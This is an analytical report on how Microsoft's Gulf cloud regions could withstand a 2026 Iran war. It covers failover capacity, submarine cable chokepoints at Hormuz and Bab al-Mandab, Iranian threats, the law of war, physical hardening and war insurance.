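Spare capacity costs less when several regions share it. If a provider has *n* equal regions and wants to survive the loss of any one, the other *n* − 1 must be able to carry the full load. Each region can then use at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of its chips on an ordinary day, so half the chips sit idle with two regions but only a fifth with five. A worldwide provider such as Microsoft can therefore back up a Gulf region more cheaply than a national company with two sites, provided the work can legally be moved abroad.

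That still requires a lot of idle equipment. To replace all the capacity that Microsoft's known licences allow in the UAE, its other regions would need spare chips equivalent to 81,900 A100s. Microsoft has not disclosed any such reserve for the Gulf. It already had difficulty meeting demand in the UAE before the war, and Gross warned in November 2026 that strain on computing capacity could bring more disruption. Both suggest that after an attack, a customer without a reservation would have to compete for chips with many others from the same region.

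Data residency rules can remove the cheaper option of sharing capacity worldwide. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it would process eligible requests to Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, inside the UAE from early 2026. Kamel told Dina that the company designed this for government, banking, energy and telecommunications customers with sensitive data. Digital Watch's *Microsoft strengthens UAE AI infrastructure* reported that Microsoft had worked with the UAE Cybersecurity Council and Dubai's electronic security centre to make the service comply with national rules. A customer that can never send its requests abroad can only fall back on other chips in the UAE. A customer that agrees in advance to emergency processing abroad would have to decide which documents the assistant could still read there.

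Moving the model also leaves behind much of what makes an AI service useful. A ministry's assistant may need an index of its files, records of earlier conversations and a version of the model trained on its own forms. All of these need copies as recent as those of the registry. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, are harder still to move. If the region fails after an agent has paid a fee but before the agent has filed the application, its replacement abroad has to find out whether the payment went through. Otherwise it may pay twice, or treat the application as complete when nobody has received it.

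The consequences will grow as more organisations use such agents. According to Dina, Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov can already manage some recurring government services for users, and the state oil company ADNOC is developing agents with Microsoft to use across its operations. Kamel wants companies to run AI throughout the organisation instead of in separate projects. If a company does this and dismisses the staff who used to do the work, it will have nobody to take over when the chips fail.

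Model training is easier to interrupt because the system saves its progress at intervals, and engineers can resume elsewhere from a copy of the latest save. If the system saves every hour and sends each file abroad, an attack sets training back by little more than an hour, plus the wait for new chips. A three-week delay may be expensive for the developer, but it does not immediately stop a hospital or ministry from working.

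A government could also plan to run a weaker service while its larger model was unavailable. A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 30 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter and can run on a single high-end chip, so a ministry could keep one on its own hardware with the disconnected version of Azure Local. It might answer routine questions and summarise documents. Staff would have to approve the work that agents had been doing alone, and would need to practise this beforehand.

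## Cable routes in and out of the Gulf

If a Gulf state keeps a copy of its civil registry in Europe, the copy stays current only while a working cable connects it to the original. After a failover to the copy, the state depends on cables more, because each clerk's entry has to travel to Europe and back. If an enemy destroys the cloud region that hosts the original and also cuts the cables, the copy remains intact but the state's offices cannot reach it.

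Cable damage can also separate an undamaged data centre from some of its users. People in Dubai reach Azure's Dubai region over fibre inside the UAE, so a local clinic could probably keep working after a break at sea. The break would affect anyone sending backups from Dubai to Europe, and a Saudi company that uses the Dubai region because Microsoft has not opened its Saudi one. The clinic could also have trouble if its software checks passwords or calls an AI model on machines abroad.

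Satellites can replace only a little of the lost cable capacity. In Ukraine, the grid operator's staff used satellite dishes to reach their systems in Azure. A dish that carries 100 megabits per second, a millionth of what a modern submarine cable can carry, is enough for clerks typing entries, but it would need almost four days to send the registry's four terabytes.

### The two straits

Any sea cable from Kuwait, Doha or Dammam to the open ocean has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest and has Iran on its northern shore. Operators have tended to lay their cables on the Omani side to stay out of Iranian waters, so the cables lie closer together.

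Cables bound for Europe then follow the coast of Arabia and enter the Red Sea through the Bab al-Mandab Strait, about 26 kilometres wide. The research firm TeleGeography estimates that more than 90 percent of data capacity between Europe and Asia runs under the Red Sea, according to *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Grenada Chronicle. Fifteen submarine cables pass through the strait, according to the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body cited in AP's *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access*. At the northern end of the Red Sea, most of these cables cross Egypt by land to reach the Mediterranean, which creates another bottleneck.

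| Azure region (open or planned) | Ways to avoid Hormuz |
|---|---|
| Dubai and Abu Dhabi | Over land to Fujairah, on the UAE's ocean coast, or through Oman |
| Doha | Over land through Saudi Arabia, or by a short sea cable to the UAE and then over land |
| Dammam | Across Saudi Arabia to the Red Sea coast, or north-west to Jordan |
| Kuwait | Over land through Saudi Arabia or Iraq |

The UAE has the easiest way around Hormuz, because Fujairah is only about 100 kilometres from Dubai and several intercontinental cables already land there. But most traffic from Fujairah to Europe still goes through Bab al-Mandab. A land cable from Dammam to Jeddah avoids both straits but joins the Red Sea cables near where several of them failed in 2025.

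### The Red Sea cuts of September 2025

On 6 September 2025, almost six months before the war, four cable systems failed in the Red Sea. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, lists them as SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE, FALCON and Europe India Gateway. Early analysis by the cable committee suggested that a commercial ship had dragged its anchor, which is the cause of about 30 percent of the world's cable faults each year. One ship probably disabled all four systems because they lay close together on the seabed.

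Gulf News reported that the cuts were near Jeddah and affected countries including India, Pakistan, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Internet providers usually have several connections and can reroute traffic when one fails, though users may notice slower service (Fortune, 2025).

Microsoft rerouted Azure traffic after the 2025 Red Sea cable cuts. In its first advisory, preserved in IsDown's *Multiple subsea fiber cuts in the Red Sea impacting global communications* (2025), the company dated the disruption from 05:45 UTC and warned of longer delays on traffic crossing the Middle East to or from Asia or Europe. Later that day it said it was no longer detecting problems with Azure (Barton, *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut*, 2025). On Sunday evening it still expected some traffic to be slower (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt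 internet*, 2025). The two statements are compatible because Azure was working but some of its traffic was taking a longer route.

Microsoft repeated on 9 September that it had rerouted traffic without interruption and that delays would last until the cables were repaired, according to IsDown's *Increased network latency on traffic routes through the Middle East* (2025). Another copy of the notice on IsDown adds that latency would not fully return to normal "in the near term". IsDown lists the two incidents as lasting about 17 and 18 hours, but those figures measure how long the notices stayed open, and the slowdown evidently lasted longer.

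Microsoft described the delay but did not quantify it in milliseconds. Kentik (2025), which monitors internet traffic, used its Cloud Latency Map to track how the cuts affected connections between cloud providers. Its data are independent evidence that the slowdown was real and reached well beyond the Red Sea.

The episode is good evidence that Microsoft can reroute traffic around several broken cables, but it is a poor test of what would happen if the whole passage closed, because most of the cables through Bab al-Mandab kept working. The four that failed had entered service between about 2005 and 2011, and newer cables carry far more, so the share of capacity lost was probably smaller than the share of cables lost.

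### Delay, capacity and survival

A backup route can keep a service running but be too slow or have too little capacity for some of its work. The usual sea route from Dubai to western Europe uses roughly 10,000 kilometres of fibre, so a round trip takes about 100 milliseconds. A detour around southern Africa is about 20,000 kilometres, which doubles the delay to 200 milliseconds. A clerk saving one form would barely notice, but if an application in Dubai has to query a database in Europe 40 times in succession to build a page, the page takes eight seconds to load instead of four.

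The extra delay hardly matters for asynchronous replication, because the system doesn't wait for the distant copy. Capacity matters much more. Suppose a bank produces two gigabits of changes every second and its backup route can carry only one. The copy in Europe is fifteen minutes out of date after half an hour, and five hours out of date after ten hours. If the bank's recovery point objective is fifteen minutes, it has missed it by a wide margin even though the connection still works. It could reduce the damage by sending payment records first and holding back less urgent files.

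If every route fails, the copy outside the Gulf stops updating. The bank can keep serving customers at home as long as its local data centre works, but its new records exist only in the Gulf.

Globally, losing all the Red Sea cables would mainly be a capacity problem. If more than 90 percent of direct capacity between Europe and Asia disappeared, the rest could carry the traffic only if operators had been using less than a tenth of the total. Some traffic could go east across the Pacific, North America and the Atlantic, with a much longer delay. Operators would have to decide whose data to carry first. Microsoft, which owns or leases capacity on many routes, would be in a better position than a small Gulf internet provider.

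### Repairs and new cables in wartime

The best-documented damage to digital infrastructure in the 2026 war was to data centres. The clearest change for cables was that the ships that lay and repair them faced more danger in the Strait of Hormuz and Bab al-Mandab. Attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz continued in mid-October, Grenada Chronicle reported. The Houthis had captured territory on Yemen's Red Sea coast in September and were fighting the Yemeni government at several places, including Bab al-Mandab.

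To repair a cable, a ship has to find the break, lift both ends from the seabed and splice in a new piece. It may have to hold its position for days, which makes it an easy target. The world has few such ships. ComplexDiscovery's *Red Sea Cable Cuts Disrupt Connectivity and Expose Global Infrastructure Risks* cites warnings from the Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, that repair capacity is limited. A ship working in a war zone also needs permits and safety guarantees, and two rival authorities may claim the right to issue them.

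Repair times varied widely even before the war. According to Gulf News, engineers repaired the PEACE cable about three weeks after a cut in March 2025, which was faster than average. The AAE-1 cable failed in December 2024 and did not return to service until 7 April. A cable that breaks once every two years is out of use about 3 percent of the time if each repair takes three weeks, and about 21 percent if each takes five months. Longer repairs also make it much more likely that a second cable will fail before the first is working again.

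Attacks on shipping can also damage cables by accident. In February 2024, a Houthi missile hit the cargo ship *Rubymar*. The crew abandoned it at anchor, and it drifted for days before it sank. Three cables in the area failed during that time, most likely because the anchor dragged across them. Some repairs took about five months, partly because of disputes over permission to work in Yemeni waters. In October 2026, Iran's security chief also threatened the region's cables.

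New cables were already running late. Meta announced in November 2025 that it had completed the main part of 2Africa, a very large cable system around Africa, but the Red Sea section was still unfinished. The fighting since then has made those waters harder to work in. A cable announced in 2026 may therefore provide no protection for years, and the danger is greatest during that time.

### Microsoft's $400 million connectivity plan

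Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on subsea and terrestrial connectivity across the Middle East by 2030. *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Smith as writing that "a diverse network of high-capacity routes" would let Microsoft reroute traffic around disruptions. Warner described the purpose as backup connectivity. Press accounts of the plan name no routes, landing points, construction dates or partners.

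The sources also disagree on whether the cable money is part of the $10 billion. Constantin states that the pledge includes it, and Warner treats the cables as part of the plan. ServerNews, summarising a report by Datacenter Dynamics, counts it as additional. Geo News says only that Microsoft "also" plans to spend it, which could mean either. The cable money covers the whole Middle East while the $10 billion covers four countries, so the two sums may overlap only partly.

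The difference is only about 4 percent of the headline figure, but it is a larger share of the new money. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, puts new spending at about $2 billion, including the cables. By that estimate, connectivity would account for a fifth of the increase. The $2 billion is a rough figure because the new plan and the UAE programme may cover different periods.

At an illustrative $30,000 per kilometre, $400 million would pay for about 13,000 kilometres of submarine cable, enough for one system from the Gulf to Europe. Microsoft is more likely to split the money among shares in several cables, leases on existing fibre and equipment at landing stations. Leasing could add a usable route within months, while a new submarine cable usually takes years. But leasing fibre on a cable through Bab al-Mandab would only add capacity, not a new route out of the Gulf.

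An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose each cable is out of service 2 percent of the time because of its own faults, and each passage is closed to every cable in it 1 percent of the time. The faults and closures are all independent. With two cables in one strait, the chance of having no connection at a given moment is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02² ≈ 0.0104.

With two cables on routes that share no point, each route is unavailable 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298 of the time, and both are unavailable

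0.0298² ≈ 0.0009

of the time.

| Connection | Average time cut off in a year |
|---|---|
| One cable | 11 days |
| Two cables in the same strait | 3.8 days |
| Ten cables in the same strait | 3.7 days |
| Two cables on separate routes | 8 hours |

Increasing the number of cables in the same strait from two to ten would cut downtime by less than four hours a year, while moving the second cable to a separate route would cut it by about three and a half days. Ten cables might still be worth buying because they would carry far more data.

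The eight-hour figure is too optimistic for the Gulf. Iran can threaten Hormuz while its Houthi allies threaten Bab al-Mandab, so closures of the two straits are not independent. Routes that look separate on a map may also share a landing station or a power supply. A ministry may even buy connections from two companies that lease fibre in the same cable.

### Routes over land

Land routes could avoid both straits and Egypt. A cable from Dammam or Kuwait could cross Saudi Arabia to Jordan and reach the Mediterranean through Israel or Syria. Another could go from Kuwait through Iraq to Turkey and join the European network there. Traffic from Doha and Dubai could reach either cable through Saudi Arabia.

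These routes could also be faster. A 5,000-kilometre fibre path from Kuwait to Frankfurt through Turkey would have a round-trip time of about 50 milliseconds, roughly half that of the sea route. Crews can usually reach a break on land by truck and repair it within hours or days, without waiting for a ship.

Land cables are easier to damage than undersea cables, though. Builders dig them up by accident, and thieves and saboteurs can reach them more easily. The signal also needs amplifying about every 80 to 100 kilometres, so a 1,200-kilometre line across Saudi Arabia needs a dozen or more small stations, each with electricity and protection. A drone that damaged one station could stop the whole line, but the station's equipment would be much easier to replace than a data centre.

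Every border a cable crosses adds a government that can delay a permit, raise the price or close the route. Operators launched the JADI cable from Jeddah through Amman and Damascus to Istanbul in 2010, and the Syrian civil war soon disrupted it. Iraq borders Iran, and armed groups allied with Tehran operate there. Iraq's government has also repeatedly shut down the internet during school exams to prevent cheating. These shutdowns don't necessarily affect data that only passes through the country, but a foreign bank would want a written exemption. A route through Israel would cross another country that Iran has attacked. Turkey is a safer place to end a route, but a cable from the Gulf has to cross Iraq or Syria to get there.

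Any land cable out of Qatar has to cross Saudi Arabia, its only land neighbour, which closed the border from June 2017 to January 2021 in a political dispute. A Doha customer with one sea cable through Hormuz and one land cable through Saudi Arabia would still be much safer than a customer with two cables through Hormuz, because neither a missile strike on the sea cable nor a dispute with Riyadh would cut both routes.

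Microsoft's $400 million will improve resilience as well as capacity only if at least some of it pays for a land route or another path that avoids the existing bottlenecks. Customers also have to connect to the Dubai cloud region, and a ministry might do so through a single line from its office even if Microsoft has three separate routes out of Dubai. The ministry can test whether it could work without its main connection by switching it off during a rehearsal, running the registry from Europe for a day, and measuring how long each entry takes and how far the copy falls behind.

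## Iranian threats and physical protection, October to December 2026

By October 2026 Iran was threatening to attack cables and data centres, which take years to build. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former Revolutionary Guard commander, said the attacks would come if the United States launched a new assault. The danger to Microsoft's sites therefore depended partly on whether an informal pause in the fighting lasted.

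### A pause without a ceasefire

The formal ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. A week later, the United States reimposed its naval blockade on Iranian ports and Iran again struck countries hosting American forces, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026). On 26 July, Iran said it had halted its attacks across the region because the Americans were holding their fire, as Gulf News' *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) reported. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two major diplomatic efforts since February had produced pauses but no lasting agreement.

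At the UN gathering in September, Iran proposed a faster agreement modelled on the June memorandum. The proposal failed, and attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz increased, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). In October, Rezaei called the latest American reply "insufficient", though he said the United States had accepted some of Iran's seven conditions.

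The pause in fighting on land between the United States and Iran appears to have held until at least the start of December. On 29 November, President Trump still spoke of a strike on Iran as a future decision. Fighting continued at sea. That day, American forces said they had destroyed an Iranian sea drone as it prepared to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Iran threatens to inflict "greatest economic crisis of the century"*.

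Saudi Arabia had no such pause, because the Houthis were attacking it from Yemen. In October they hit the same terminal at Riyadh's international airport twice in two days, and the first strike killed 12 people. On 24 November a strike on a tower in Riyadh's financial district injured 11. CBS News' *Oil prices continue slow decline despite ongoing attacks on tankers* reported that a few days earlier the Houthis had told "all investment companies, investors and capital" to leave the country immediately. Microsoft had promised to open its Saudi cloud region in November. The region is in Dammam, on the far side of the country from Yemen, but Houthi drones and missiles reached the oil facilities near Dammam in 2021.

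Israel could also end the pause. Swaney (2026), relaying an Associated Press report in the newsletter *Iran Warns of a U.S. Crash Worse Than 1929 if War Resumes*, writes that in late November Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu sought American support for a new attack on Iran but backed off after Washington discouraged him. Israel would have carried out the strike itself, but Netanyahu wanted American help against Iran's retaliation. Trump said he had given no green light, but his public statements are a poor guide to timing. The *Global Times* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites an Axios report that Trump said in February he had not decided on an attack when he had already ordered it for the next day. A customer in Dubai should therefore not expect enough warning to copy its data abroad.

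### What Iran threatened

Rezaei's threats followed others from the spring, which differed in what they covered.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the threat | Targets | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2 April | Telegram channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards | 18 named companies, including Microsoft and G42 | They accused the companies of enabling Israeli and American operations |
| 3 April | Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari | Energy and technology companies in the region with American shareholders; the Stargate UAE site | If the US carried out its threats against Iranian power plants |
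| 10–12 October | Rezaei | Cables, data centres, AI facilities and other sites | If intense fighting resumed |
| 30 November | Rezaei | Data centres that American AI investors were building in the region | If the US restarted the war |

Of these four threats, only the list of 18 companies, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), is known to name Microsoft. Rezaei spoke of American companies in general, both in remarks reported by news agencies and in his post on X of 30 November. In the post, which Inquisitr's *Iran's Mohsen Rezaei says retaliation for U.S. attack would cause crisis* (2026) reproduced, he promised "the destruction of US economic lifelines in the region".

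The other threats also cover Microsoft. Zolfaghari's condition, as IT Brief New Zealand quoted it, covered regional companies "that have American shareholders". That includes Microsoft's partner G42, partly because Microsoft owns a stake in it.

Rezaei's November threat was narrower than his October one, at least as worded. It concerned unfinished buildings, which hold no customer records and few chips, so an attack would mainly cost the owner money and delay the project. Microsoft's 200 megawatts of new UAE capacity and any construction in Kuwait would fit that description. The October threat covered working data centres and cables, where an attack would do customers far more harm. PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), an interview with Rezaei on Iranian state television, also referred to data centres and AI sites in general. Rezaei did not withdraw the wider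 threat in his November remarks.

### How credible the threats are

Iran has already struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, both on one day in March. It also damaged American military positions, which are much better defended. In September, CBS News published photographs of widespread damage to these positions across the Middle East, and the Pentagon's inspector general estimated equipment losses in the war at up to $3.7 billion, including nearly 60 aircraft.

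Secrecy offers data centres little protection either. Zolfaghari's video included a map of the Stargate UAE site, near Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi. The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Gulf air defences are the main reason to doubt Rezaei's prediction. Stephen N R (2026) writes in the Gulf News article *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that the Gulf states have shown they can intercept attacks and protect critical infrastructure, and that the ability to launch an attack does not guarantee the damage Rezaei predicted. This is true of a country as a whole but less reassuring for a single building. In early March, the UAE stopped about 94 percent of the drones it detected.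 If each drone aimed at a data centre has a 6 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* drones gets through is 1 − 0.94ⁿ. The last column shows the effect of extra defences that stop 99 percent.

| Drones aimed at one site | At least one gets through, 94% stopped | At least one gets through, 99% stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 46% | 10% |
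| 20 | 71% | 18% |
| 50 | 95% | 39% |

Some of the drones that got through in March fell on empty ground, so the real chance of a hit is lower. It is higher if a large wave exhausts the interceptors. In either case, an attacker that launches 20 drones at one building has a good chance of hitting it despite ordinary national defences. Iran launched hundreds at the UAE in the first three days of the war.

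Analysts disagree more about Iran's intentions and what an attack would achieve. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued in April that the threat was "not mere rhetoric" because the Guards had already struck commercial data centres. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London quoted in the Global Times, also takes Rezaei's threat seriously. He thinks it was aimed at Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington, to make the Gulf capitals urge the Americans not to attack. He expects it to change the cost and location of AI investment in the Gulf but not to end the region's ambitions. Sam Winter-Levy, quoted in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), expected physical attacks on data centres to become more common as AI grew more important.

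Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, accepts that the March strikes were deliberate but argues that they failed in their aim of making investors hesitate. Microsoft's September plan is consistent with that argument. Stephen N R adds that attacking civilian technology could widen the war and damage Iran's relations with its neighbours. These risks help explain why Iran might hold back during the pause. But Iran accepted the same risks in March, and they would restrain it much less once American bombing resumed.

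Rezaei's economic prediction is much less credible than his military threat. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports his claim that attacking the data centres could trigger the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that no American family's wealth would escape. Microsoft's capital spending on data centres in the UAE up to the end of 2025 was more than $4.6 billion, or about ten days of its planned capital spending for 2026. The figure in the headline of PressTV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) is hard to reconcile with the cost of the projects. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, and at that price $2 trillion would buy more than 13 times the five gigawatts that the UAE plans in total.

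An attack could still reduce the value of technology companies' shares by more than the buildings are worth if investors concluded that other sites were unsafe. But most American computing capacity is outside the Gulf. The International Energy Agency, which Stephen N R cites, expects the United States alone to have about half of the world's data-centre market by 2030. Gulf customers whose records and services depend on the buildings have the most to lose.

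### Military customers and the law of war

The Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. That reason applies to Microsoft too, because both companies sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Whether a Microsoft data centre would be a lawful target depends on what that building is used for.

Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a military may attack an object only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage". Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers think this definition binds all states as customary law. A data centre running software that chooses targets for an air force could meet both conditions, even if nearly all its other customers were civilian. The attacker would then have to weigh the expected harm to civilians,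 such as patients whose hospital loses its records, against the military gain, and take feasible steps to reduce that harm.

A company's customer list does not show which of its data centres serve a particular customer. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure. Microsoft reviewed its own business records and found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Destroying an Azure site in Dubai would not have affected data held there. In September, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry.

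Microsoft carried out that review without opening the customer's files. This protects privacy, and government customers would insist on it, but it also means the company may not know whether a particular building is used for military work. Microsoft could lower the risk to its civilian customers by keeping military work out of its commercial Gulf regions and saying so publicly. No public record shows that the Pentagon uses those regions, or that Microsoft has ruled it out. The Gulf states' own armed forces are a harder problem, since they may want their data stored at home. Separate sites for them would keep military data out of the buildings that hold civilian systems such as civil registries.

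Such a separation would strengthen Microsoft's legal position more than its safety. Zolfaghari threatened companies for having American shareholders, regardless of what their computers do. Rezaei spoke of damaging American families' wealth and the capital market. Neither American ownership nor financial damage is a military advantage in the protocol's sense. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and treats some economic activity that sustains a war, such as oil exports, as a legitimate target. Iran could try to borrow that argument, but the link between a half-built data centre and the American war effort is much more remote than that between oil revenue and an army's budget.

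Calling an attack retaliation would not help Iran either. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, although states disagree about whether that particular ban binds states that have not ratified the protocol. The law may make Iran's neighbours less willing to excuse an attack, but it cannot physically prevent one, so companies and governments still have to protect the buildings.

### Dispersal, hardening and air defence

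Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for a 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. Rather than build all five gigawatts there, it would probably spread the capacity across a network of sites around the country. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is expected to stay at the campus, with some protection against air attack. G42, Microsoft's partner, told Reuters that work on the project was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

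Dispersal prevents one attack from destroying everything. It works well for answering users' questions, because separate groups of chips can each serve some of the users. It works less well for training a large model, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly and distance slows them down. Ordinary cloud services still need zones close enough together to copy data synchronously.

Scattering buildings also gives the defenders more places to protect. In a hypothetical attack, 20 drones target ten equal buildings, two at each, and any drone that gets through disables one building. If the buildings share a campus whose own air defences stop 99 percent of drones, the expected loss is about 2 percent of capacity. If they are scattered and rely on national defences that stop 94 percent, it is about 12 percent. But if all ten campus buildings depend on one substation and the attacker sends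 every drone at it, the chance of losing the whole campus at once rises to 18 percent. A defended campus can therefore be safer on average, provided that each building has its own power and cooling, but scattered sites are better protection against a total loss.

Hardening data centers reduces the damage from a hit. UAE officials were considering using blast-resistant concrete, putting buildings underground, and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the country is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains. A thick concrete roof can protect servers from a drone with a warhead of about 50 kilograms. It offers much less protection from a ballistic missile, which may carry ten times as much explosive and arrive at several times the speed of sound.

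Even a deeply buried data centre needs equipment on the surface. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a 100-megawatt site has to remove almost 100 megawatts of heat, usually through outdoor cooling units. Power lines and transformers are also exposed. If a drone destroys this equipment, even undamaged servers have to shut down, and a large replacement transformer can take more than a year to arrive. Backup power and cooling, which the UAE plan also includes, may therefore prevent more downtime than a thicker roof. The backups work best at some distance from the main equipment, with blast walls in between. Ukraine has protected many transformers with stone-filled cages and concrete shelters, which can be added to existing sites.

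Microsoft can still protect its Dubai and Doha data centres better, although it is too late to put them underground. Amazon's losses in March suggest some cheap measures. Fire-resistant walls between server halls, and power supplies that crews can shut off one hall at a time, would limit the spread of a fire and the disruption from fighting it. Microsoft could agree the shut-off procedure with the local fire service and rehearse it. Where it rents space from a company such as Khazna, it would have to write these requirements into the lease.

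The company also depends on the state for air defence. It can pay for cameras, nets and concrete, but governments do not normally let private firms operate interceptor missiles. The UAE's redesign includes interceptors and electronic jamming, and Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI's $30B UAE data center, threatens 'total destruction' in warning* reported that the country was preparing air defences around Stargate in the spring. Jamming can also block the satellite signals that many data centres use to set their clocks, so these centres need accurate clocks of their own to keep databases in step when those signals are lost.

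Interceptors are scarce, and during an attack a government may defend airports, power stations and desalination plants before data centres. It may also favour a national champion's campus over Microsoft's three zones in Dubai. A data centre near an air base could benefit from the base's protection, but Iran has attacked Al Dhafra during the war, and a missile that misses the base may hit the data centre. The UAE could reduce that danger by dispersing the AI campus, with later phases built further from the base.

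### What war insurance covers

Companies can try to insure against attacks they cannot prevent, and specialist insurers sell several levels of cover for war and political violence. The narrowest policies cover terrorism and sabotage, wider ones add riots and rebellion, and the widest also include war between states. A company with only terrorism cover would probably have no claim for damage from a drone that the Revolutionary Guards said they had launched.

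It would be easier to dispute whether a Houthi attack was terrorism or war. Saudi authorities called the November strike in Riyadh a "terrorist attack", yet the Houthis control territory, field an army and are at war with the kingdom. A court or arbitrator deciding a claim would apply the policy's definitions, not the government's description. A company opening a site in Dammam therefore needs cover for both terrorism and war, preferably from the same insurer, so that two insurers don't each say the other should pay.

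The amount of cover is likely to be a bigger problem than the wording. At Stargate's cost of $30 million per megawatt, 200 megawatts of AI capacity is worth about $6 billion. An illustrative war policy with a $500 million limit and a premium of 2 percent of that limit would cost $10 million a year and pay for one twelfth of a total loss. Insurers set such limits because one night of attacks could bring claims from dozens of clients in the same city. They also usually renew the cover each year, while a data centre has to earn money for a decade or more. An owner who has cover when construction starts may therefore have lost it by the time the expensive chips arrive.

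Smaller customers are worse off. Business interruption insurance generally pays only if the policy covers the cause of the damage, and it usually doesn't cover war. Cyber insurance can cover a cloud outage, but many policies exclude war and physical damage. If a clinic in Dubai lost its records system for weeks, it might find that none of its policies covered the loss, and Microsoft's standard terms would give it no compensation either.

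Governments can cover war losses that private insurers will not. Israel, for example, has a state fund that compensates property owners for war damage. A Gulf government that wants hyperscalers to keep building could offer to cover losses above a certain amount. Neither Microsoft nor any of the four governments has announced such an arrangement. If one exists, local taxpayers bear part of the risk of Microsoft's plan.

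### Microsoft's plans since the threats

By 5 December, Microsoft had not announced any cuts, delays or relocations in its Gulf plan. It opened its innovation centre in Kuwait five weeks after Rezaei's October threat, though an office for training and demonstrations is a much smaller commitment than a cloud region. It has not said publicly how it will protect its Gulf sites from drones, or whether the September budget includes the cost. If it does, part of the $10 billion will go to protective measures such as concrete and spare transformers instead of computing capacity.

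The Saudi region was still not open on 28 November, four days after the strike on Riyadh's financial district. Microsoft had not linked this to the strike, and a provider may delay an opening for ordinary technical reasons. In the UAE, neither Microsoft nor G42 has said whether the 200 megawatts of capacity due from Khazna will be on the Abu Dhabi campus, or whether the new plan for that campus will change where or when the capacity opens.
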